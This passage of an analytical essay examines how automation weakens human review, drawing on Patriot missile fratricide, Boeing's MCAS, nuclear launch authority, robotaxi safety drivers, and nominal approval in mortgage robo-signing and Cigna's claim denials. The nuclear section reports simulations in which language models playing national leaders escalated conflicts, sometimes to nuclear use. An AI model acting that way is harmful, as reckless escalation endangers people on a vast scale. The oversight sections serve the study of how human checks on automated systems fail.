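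The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, and the rules for firing at such missiles were not strict enough. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew had incomplete information. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

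The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance more widely in 2005. It blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, weak links between batteries and other sensors, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost anything a battery detected was therefore friendly, and even a very small error rate could kill allied pilots. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

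The army did need to act fast against missiles, but it applied the same habits to aircraft, where a false alarm was far more likely and just as deadly. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have been enough. A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, but had little information beyond the system's own classification. The same problem arises when officers approve military targets within seconds.

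### MCAS

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle. A program called MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. After the pilots corrected it, MCAS could act again within five seconds.

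On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The following March, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. It found that Boeing had made MCAS depend on one sensor, assumed too much about how pilots would respond, and left the system out of the pilots' manuals. Mechanics had also fitted a wrongly calibrated sensor, and the crew had struggled to manage the aircraft amid several alarms. The 2020 majority report of the US House transportation committee heavily blamed Boeing for concealing information and the Federal Aviation Administration for weak oversight. It described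 a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within about three seconds.

Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and the false sensor readings that triggered it. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed about MCAS but complained that the Ethiopian report neglected the crew's performance. The Americans attributed the sensor's failure to a bird strike, and the Ethiopians attributed it to an electrical fault.

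Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail surface. A different Lion Air crew did this on the same aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too, but their aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand. When the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Auto GCAS acts in the last fraction of a second because a person can't react that fast. Boeing, by contrast, relied on a startled pilot to diagnose and correct an MCAS fault within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

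### Whether the fast part can be kept separate

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of the overall system while machines handle the parts that are too fast for people. That depends on what they call "tightly scoped automated tools" in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which they think engineers are good at building. The claim is easier to judge if we ask what each system can do, what happens if it acts wrongly, and who can switch it off.

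| System | Is its action bounded? | Is a wrong activation usually safe? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Yes, it stops the chain reaction | Yes, if cooling continues | Nobody is supposed to halt it midway |
| Auto GCAS | Yes, one roll and pull-up | Usually | The pilot |
| Emergency braking | Yes, it only brakes | Usually, though another car may hit from behind | Under the US rule, almost no driver |
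| Airborne collision avoidance | Yes, a climb or descent | Usually, if both crews comply | The pilots, though the rules tell them to obey |
| Patriot in 2003 | No, it destroys the target | No | The crew, with about a minute to decide |
| MCAS before the redesign | Each movement was, but the total was not | No, near the ground | Pilots who understood the fault in time |

The first four systems support Narayanan and Kapoor. Each can do only one simple thing, and doing it by mistake rarely hurts anyone. But only a few of the people they protect can refuse that protection, so people have "control of the whole" in a fairly limited sense. A driver still decides where to go and how fast, but can no longer choose not to brake for a pedestrian.

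Boeing also thought it had built a tightly scoped tool. An early version of MCAS required two kinds of evidence before it acted and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, stopped requiring one of the two kinds of evidence and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly, so the total movement could exceed the limit. A series of engineering changes can take a tool beyond its original scope, and a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's description may not notice. The MCAS case also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that aviation regulators have held automation to existing safety standards.

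Their forecast leaves out military AI, so it doesn't cover Patriot, but Patriot shows a limit of their method. Engineers can make a fast action safe by choosing one that does little harm when it is mistaken, such as braking or dropping control rods. An air defence battery has no such option, because its job is to destroy something quickly. Automatic liquidation in blockchain lending is similar, because the protective step itself takes the borrower's property.

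### Why people still launch nuclear weapons

A decision to launch nuclear weapons has the highest stakes and one of the shortest deadlines. A missile from a distant silo takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. After officers have checked the warning and briefed the president, the president has only a few minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

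Some nuclear-armed states nevertheless say that people will decide whether to use these weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress adopted a similar statement of policy in December 2024. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy promises human political control of the country's nuclear weapons at all times, however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

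No outsider can verify these promises, and they differ in scope. The American wording covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement that Xi joined covers only the decision. This could matter because a president who relies on a machine's account of an attack may have little left to judge. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that a Pentagon plan would connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to analyse incoming information. They also describe simulations in which Rivera and colleagues told five language models to act as national leaders. All five escalated conflicts at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Nothing was at stake in the simulations, so they are weak evidence of what a real command system would do, but they are a good reason not to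 give an AI system authority over nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union came closest to removing people from nuclear launch decisions. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, could send launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack killed the leadership. According to Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command, leaders had to activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, duty officers in a protected bunker would decide whether to launch. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Other former Soviet officials interviewed in the early 1990s gave less consistent accounts, and some described a launch that sensors alone could trigger. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter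 was still in service, but this did not settle how much of it is automatic. The more detailed accounts leave the launch decision to people, but nobody outside Russia can confirm them.

The delay formula helps explain this restraint. Launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so F is about as large as a loss can be. Warnings are also very unreliable. In 1979, a training program loaded into an American warning computer made it display a massive Soviet strike. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled the launch of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Suppose one serious warning in 1,000 is real, and waiting for a person makes retaliation too late half the time. Review is then worthwhile unless failing to retaliate is more than about 2,000 times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

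States have also paid to make waiting less dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear powers came to seek a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Submarines that an enemy can't find give a president less reason to launch before the warning has been confirmed. Yarynich defended Perimeter on similar grounds, arguing that leaders who trusted it would feel less pressure to act on a doubtful alarm. A short deadline can therefore be partly a choice, and an organisation that wants to keep a person in charge can pay for more time to decide, although this isn't possible for an F-16 half a second from the ground.

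Other motives may matter as much as this calculation. Political leaders rarely give up the power to start or avoid a war willingly, and a commander might fear a faulty machine more than an enemy. No state is known to have built a fully automatic nuclear launch system, despite decades of nuclear rivalry. This is evidence against the idea that an arms race must remove people from the largest decisions, though states did not have AI as capable as today's during those decades.

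### Time, wages and training

Even when the stakes are very high, people do not always approve each decision. A reactor can shut down, a fighter jet can pull up and a car can brake without anyone's approval, and in each case the high stakes helped to justify removing the need for approval.

However, these systems are poor evidence that organizations remove human review to save wages. Reactor operators and fighter pilots kept their jobs when the systems arrived. Carmakers don't pay the people who drive their cars, so automatic braking saves them no wages either. In most of these cases, the person stayed, and the system took over only the decisions they could not make in time.

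MCAS is the partial exception, because money did affect the human check on it. Boeing wanted airlines to avoid simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if such training proved necessary. That gave Boeing a reason to play down a system that pilots needed to understand. Airlines still paid for pilots in the cockpit, but Boeing saved money by not giving those pilots the knowledge that would have let them intervene.

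## Taking the safety driver out of robotaxis

Robotaxis are the clearest case of companies delegating lethal risk to machines partly to save a wage. A robotaxi company pays a safety driver to sit in the self-driving car and take over when it makes a mistake, and the company saves that wage as soon as it lets the car drive alone. Automatic braking, by contrast, saves a carmaker no wages. Safety drivers don't approve each turn in advance, so their job is closer to monitoring than to human review in the strict sense, but they are the last people who can prevent a fatal mistake.

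### What a driver costs per mile

If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 12 miles an hour in city traffic, the driver adds $2.50 to the cost of every mile.

In 2024, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, and the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million. Deaths therefore cost about 16 cents per mile. Including injuries, property damage and lost quality of life, NHTSA put the total harm from crashes in 2019 at $1.37 trillion, or about 42 cents per mile. At today's prices it might be 55 cents, which is still far below $2.50.

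A driver who prevents 80% of that harm is worth $2.50 a mile only if the car would otherwise cause about $3.13 of harm a mile, almost six times the average. On this arithmetic, even a company that paid for every injury would remove the driver while its cars were still several times as dangerous as ordinary ones. A company with a liability cap might remove the driver sooner.

Crashes are more common in cities. According to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, human drivers have 3.90 crashes involving an injury per million miles on the kinds of streets its cars use. A safety driver who prevented all of these crashes would be worth the wage only if the average crash cost more than $641,000. The average is probably much lower, because most injuries are minor, and the Department of Transportation values preventing a minor injury at 0.3% of the value of preventing a death,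 or about $41,000. In San Francisco, where the human rate is 7.47, the break-even cost falls to about $335,000, so a safety driver comes closer to being worth the wage.

Putting drivers back into Waymo's own cars is much harder to justify. Those cars covered 170.7 million miles without a driver through December 2025, and paying drivers for those miles would have cost about $427 million in wages. The cars had roughly 120 crashes involving an injury, of which three were serious or fatal. If drivers had prevented all of these crashes, the benefit would have been about $117 million, counting each of the three as a death and each of the others as one moderate injury, valued at $644,000.

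A fatal crash costs millions and is irreversible, but that may not be enough to keep a safety driver in the car. The company pays the driver for every mile, and very few miles contain a crash, so the decision depends on the expected cost of crashes per mile, which is small.

However, a company can lose far more from a crash than the victims do. Suppose one notorious crash would destroy a $10 billion business. Even if such a crash happened only once in four billion miles, a driver who could prevent it would be worth $2.50 a mile to the company. This is the best argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in market discipline. But a robotaxi business is probably worth $10 billion only if it can eventually run without drivers, so fear of losing the business can lead the company to remove drivers later but gives it no reason to keep them permanently.

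### Uber's cut from two operators to one

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The federal accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, discarding her earlier positions each time. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to delay braking for a second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

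Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person over September and October. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the logging simpler and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Running more cars with the same staff lowers the labor cost of each car, though Uber did not describe the change as a way to save on wages.

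The NTSB concluded that Uber's cut from two operators to one removed a layer of safety. The second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence would have reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

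Uber made this cut much too early. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Days after Herzberg's death, the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by its operators in Arizona. At $2.50 a mile, an operator cost at most about $32.50 per intervention, which was worth paying if one intervention in 420,000 saved a life. A second operator had fewer errors left to catch, but the software was so immature that the second wage was probably worth paying too.

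The crash also shows why a single monitor becomes less useful as the software improves. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automatic system's failures when those failures are rare. In the formula for the review threshold, the share of errors the reviewer catches (k) therefore falls along with the error rate (p), and both changes weaken the case for keeping the driver.

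Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again and used a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away. The cars kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

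### Waymo's stages and Cruise's collapse

Waymo took its drivers out more gradually. In 2017 it began running some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat and its own employees as passengers. It opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020. Waymo (2023) reported that in their first million miles without anyone at the wheel, its cars had two collisions of the kind that drivers report to the police.

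Waymo still repeats these stages in each new city. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon take the human specialist out of its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, carrying only employees at first and the public later. At the same time, it was putting specialists into a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, so it evidently does not assume that a good record in one vehicle carries over to another.

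Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In August 2023, California let it charge for rides there at all hours. On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. A person at the wheel of the Cruise car might not have avoided hitting her but would very probably have realised that she was under the car.

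Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. It paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal settlement, but the suspension did much more damage. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably one of several causes.

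### Tesla removes the monitor, then the steering wheel

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, in Model Y cars with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. It started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Three months earlier, Tesla had said its Austin robotaxis had driven about 250,000 miles. Human drivers have about one injury crash over that distance, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of safety. Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with related software, but they were supervising it, so that record reflects the driver and the software together.

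On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. In Europe, a vehicle needs approval before it can carry passengers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*).

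NHTSA opened an investigation the day the service began. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) asks what data Tesla relied on and whether Tesla had decided that some standards did not apply to the car. One standard, for example, requires a foot control for the brakes. A week later, the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with $139 million at stake, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Removing the safety drivers from a thousand robotaxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would save almost $139 million in wages every year.

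Tesla answered by the end of October but marked the whole file confidential (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026). The investigation has not stopped the service. Tesla's engineering chief said in October that the company aimed to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year (Claims Journal, *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe*, 2026).

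This investigation covers the car's equipment and does not settle whether the software drives well enough to need no human check. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explains that even when NHTSA grants an exemption from the standards, it considers vehicle performance, such as stopping distance, and not the overall safety of the self-driving system. NHTSA can investigate dangerous driving separately. In October it began evaluating a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones and includes three links to video footage (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

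Building robotaxis without steering wheels also makes it harder to bring safety drivers back. Uber put its second operator back after Tempe, and Cruise resumed some of its driving in 2024 with people at the wheel. Tesla would have to refit its Cybercabs to do the same. It can do this for tests. The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* reports that about two dozen Cybercabs in Detroit have temporary steering wheels and human drivers. But the cost of refitting a fleet gives Tesla a financial reason not to bring drivers back, even if the crash record turns out badly.

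### What the crash data can establish

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record. It publishes data comparing its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, drawing on the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The rates below are crashes per million miles through December 2025, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
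| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% fewer |

Waymo's newest figures add Atlanta and cover more than 270 million miles through June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes involving an injury and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. An earlier peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries (cited in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*).

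The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but this is a national estimate and may not suit these cities. It doesn't correct the rate for serious crashes, which probably makes the human record look better than it is. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance.

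How safe Waymo looks also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Hunter College researchers found Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area. Professional drivers are arguably a better comparison for a taxi service than the average motorist, because that average includes drunk and teenage drivers. But the study compares Waymo's cars in several cities with drivers in New York, where streets and speeds differ, and the two sets of data may define a serious injury differently. Waymo's own comparison is stronger because it compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas.

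A better average safety record can also hide unusual failures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Most of the children involved were in no danger, but a human driver with Waymo's crash record probably wouldn't make that mistake repeatedly.

There is much less data on Tesla. Motorhead counted 24 crashes in federal reports for Tesla's driverless cars through September 2026, over nearly two million miles. That is about one every 80,000 miles, but the count includes very minor contact, so it can't fairly be compared with the injury rates in the table. Human drivers would have had fewer than one serious crash over the same distance, so we can infer almost nothing about Tesla's rate of serious injuries from a count of zero or one.

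The labels in the federal reports can also mislead. One Tesla report from September was filed as a minor injury with hospitalization after the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) repeats a count of eight Cybercab crashes in two months. But only four happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

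These companies all removed safety drivers before proving on the road that their cars were safer than human drivers. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's rate of serious crashes is below the human rate in the table takes about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash. Showing that its rate of deaths is below the national rate takes about 250 million miles without a death. When Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, it had reported about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with someone at the wheel. It had also run simulations and closed-course tests, but most of the statistical proof came after it removed the drivers.

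The companies still differed greatly in what they knew at the time. Waymo had driven millions of supervised miles in the same area and expanded in steps small enough that it could stop if the results were bad. Uber cut its second operator while its software could not anticipate pedestrians crossing mid-block, which its operators encountered on the road. Tesla was closer to Uber because it had done little relevant driving before it removed its monitors, but it began with a small fleet, and no comparable disaster has followed. Cruise falls somewhere between because it had driven more than a million driverless miles before the October crash but had not prepared its cars for a person trapped underneath.

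### What remote staff can do in time

Companies that remove the safety driver usually keep people in a control centre. In remote assistance, a person answers a query from the car or suggests a route, and the software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Either can help a car that has already stopped, for instance behind a lorry blocking the road, but isn't much use in an emergency. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet every second, so it would go 220 feet if a remote worker needed five seconds to open the video, understand the scene and respond. Even Uber's operator, with a clear view of the road, would have had only two to four seconds to react. The Cruise car began dragging the pedestrian so soon after the impact that remote staff had little chance to intervene.

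Remote driving can also cause crashes. According to Walford, a Tesla in Houston stopped on a dead-end street, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Motorhead found five reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi when it crashed, and none among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. These counts are a commentator's reading of the reports, but they fit the pattern of remote staff handling the cases that the software can't.

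The savings depend on how many cars each remote worker covers. At $30 an hour, one worker for every 40 cars costs about 6 cents per mile. But removing the driver did not eliminate Cruise's wage bill. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the company had employed about 1.5 workers for every car and that they had intervened every few miles.

Sharing one worker among many cars also fails when all the cars need help at once. According to Walford, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. Waymo said the dark traffic lights caused a surge of requests for its remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. A car with a driver would not have needed that confirmation. If 40 workers each took 30 seconds per request, the last of 1,600 cars would wait 20 minutes.

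### Whether the safer companies won

The industry's record still mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safer self-driving companies have done better. Waymo now serves more than ten cities, while Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise no longer exist. Cruise is the best evidence for a causal link between safety and success, because California took away its permits over a crash and how the company handled the aftermath.

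With only four companies to compare, though, the effects of safety and money are hard to separate. Alphabet could afford years of slow testing, so its money may explain both Waymo's caution and its survival. General Motors might eventually have abandoned Cruise's expensive business even without the crash.

The AI Futures Project expects the boldest adopters to set the pace, and Tesla is the company to watch for this. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes how Zoox also self-certified a vehicle without human controls, in 2022. NHTSA investigated, and a standoff of about two years followed, until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. Zoox received one in the summer of 2026, but the law limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. If Tesla's certification stands, Tesla will face no such limit, and Zoox will be at a disadvantage despite having gone through the exemption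 process.

Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to ignore that process "gobsmacking" (Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026)). But the government is also moving closer to Tesla's position. NHTSA says that it is working on eight rule changes, including ones for brake pedals and mirrors, and that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

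So far, Tesla does not seem to have made Waymo less careful. Six months after Tesla began removing its monitors, Waymo was still using specialists and employee-only trials in new places. If the boldest company were setting the pace, rivals would be shortening these stages to keep up, and there is little sign of that yet. Tesla's influence is easier to see in the contest over federal rules than in how its competitors test their cars.

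The two readings differ on which company succeeds, but both are consistent with every company trying to remove the safety driver. Waymo, the most cautious of the four, has removed the driver on a far larger scale than Tesla. Robotaxis are a counterexample to the claim that people will stay in charge of any decision that can kill someone. The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's actual position, since Waymo built up a record before it expanded and lost no business by being careful.

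Regulation also affects how soon a company can remove its safety drivers. Tesla removed its monitors in Texas, but it cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, where Waymo and Zoox can, according to Motorhead. California requires a permit first, so Tesla has had to wait there even though it has the same wages to save.

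## Human approval given in seconds

A robotaxi company can save a driver's wage by removing the driver, if regulators allow it. Insurers, lenders and armies often can't remove the person, because a law, a contract or their own policy requires someone to approve each decision. They can still save most of the wage by having that person spend less time on each decision. Approval then becomes nominal, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect in many settings where a person must approve everything.

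### Why the signature outlasts the review

Suppose a reviewer costs w per minute and spends t minutes on each case. The share of errors the reviewer catches, k(t), rises with the time spent. If the machine errs with probability p, an error loses L, and the institution bears a share s of that loss, then each decision costs the institution

wt + sp[1 − k(t)]L,

assuming the reviewer adds no errors. Another minute of review saves the institution money only while spLk′(t) is greater than w, where k′(t) is the extra share of errors that one more minute would catch. A rule that demands a signature keeps t above zero, but it doesn't stop the institution from cutting t to a second.

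Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute, a machine errs on 1% of cases, and each error causes a loss of $100,000. If one more minute of review per case would catch another 5% of the errors, it prevents $50 of expected loss. An institution that bears the whole loss should pay for that minute, but one that bears 1% of the loss would save only 50 cents, so it won't. An insurer that profits from wrong refusals loses money on careful review, because it pays the reviewer's wage and also the valid claims that the reviewer finds.

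A manager can get reviewers to stop reading cases just by raising their quota. A reviewer with 400 working minutes and 1,000 cases has 24 seconds for each, even if the manual requires careful examination.

### How to tell whether a review is real

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how scientists supervise AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that a supervisor must understand the system adequately, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and have the chance to step in before a failure does damage. They write that oversight "becomes nominal" when people have too little visibility or control. These conditions are hard to inspect from outside, but four signs of them can be measured.

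The simplest check is whether reviewers have enough time for each case. An institution can divide its reviewers' working minutes by the number of cases and compare the result with the minutes a careful decision takes. It can find out how long a careful decision takes by asking experienced reviewers to decide a sample of cases without seeing the machine's answer.

Computer logs can show whether reviewers open the underlying record, and for how long. It also matters whether that record contains information the machine didn't have. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary can check its arithmetic but can't verify the facts it relies on.

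Reviewers must also be able to reverse the machine's decision without penalty. If approving takes one click but reversing takes a written justification, a second signature and a conversation with a supervisor, reviewers have a reason to approve. A target that counts reversals against them has the same effect.

The last sign is how often reviewers overrule the machine, compared with how often it is wrong. If reviewers catch a share k of its errors and wrongly change a share a of all decisions, their overrule rate is

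o = kp + a.

The share of a machine's errors that reviewers catch can't exceed their overrule rate divided by the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong on 10% of cases and reviewers overrule it on 0.5%, they catch at most one error in twenty. A high overrule rate doesn't show that reviewers catch most errors, because they might be overruling correct decisions.

An institution can estimate k by slipping cases with known errors into the queue, but this may flatter its reviewers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, explains why. Let m be the chance that the machine errs on a particular case, and h the chance that the checker would miss that error. Averaged over all cases, the share of decisions in which an error gets past both is

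E[m]E[h] + Cov(m, h).

The covariance is positive when the cases that mislead the machine also tend to mislead the checker. Ghanem compares the share of errors that escape review with the share expected if the two failed independently. Suppose the machine errs on 10% of cases and reviewers miss 20% of the planted errors. If the failures were independent, 2% of decisions would still be wrong after review. If an audit finds 6%, the ratio is 3, and reviewers are missing 60% of the machine's own errors.

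### Ten thousand affidavits a month

Human approval can be nominal even without AI. After the American housing crash, mortgage companies foreclosed on homes faster than their staff could handle the paperwork. In states where foreclosure goes through the courts, an employee had to swear to the details of the debt from personal knowledge. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they said. He had roughly one working minute for each. Other large lenders had similar arrangements, and the press called the practice robo-signing.

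GMAC paused evictions in 23 states in September 2010. It described the fault as procedural and said the facts in the affidavits were accurate. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies in 2011, and their findings partly supported GMAC's account. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. In some of those cases, the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or had legal protection as a member of the armed forces, which someone reading the file might have noticed.

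The low error rate helps explain why lenders stopped reading the files. If 99% of files are in order, a lender gains little from checking them, while a family that wrongly loses its home bears most of the loss. But the lenders had underestimated their own risk. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required the people who sign affidavits to review the records behind them, and it barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encourage haste. The pay rule addresses the pressure from quotas but doesn't specify how long a review should take.

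### Cigna's batches of denials

The American health insurer Cigna has a system, PXDX, that compares each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

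Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases each had handled, and one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. There is no published figure for how often doctors rejected the system's recommendation, but former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard totals were all denials.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't prevent anyone from getting care because they happen after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give details.

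Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, offered a better defence. He said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one manually would be an administrative burden. On this view, experts do the review when they draw up the list, so nobody needs to repeat it for every patient. That could be reasonable if Cigna regularly checked how often the list was wrong. But the same argument supports dropping the doctor's signature, because it tells the patient that a doctor has considered the claim.

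Nick van Terheyden's case shows what the list could miss. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though one could hardly have been documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

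In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying all claims for the test without review, and it estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, those denials would have cost $3.6 million to process, more than they would have saved. If state law had ensured a real examination before each denial, the cost alone would have protected these patients, because Cigna would have found it cheaper to pay their claims.

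Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, but the decisions were small and mostly reversible, since each claim was for a few hundred dollars and patients had a right of appeal. PXDX is therefore clear evidence that people can sign off on decisions without reviewing them, but weak evidence about high-stakes decisions.

### The algorithm and the length of a nursing-home stay

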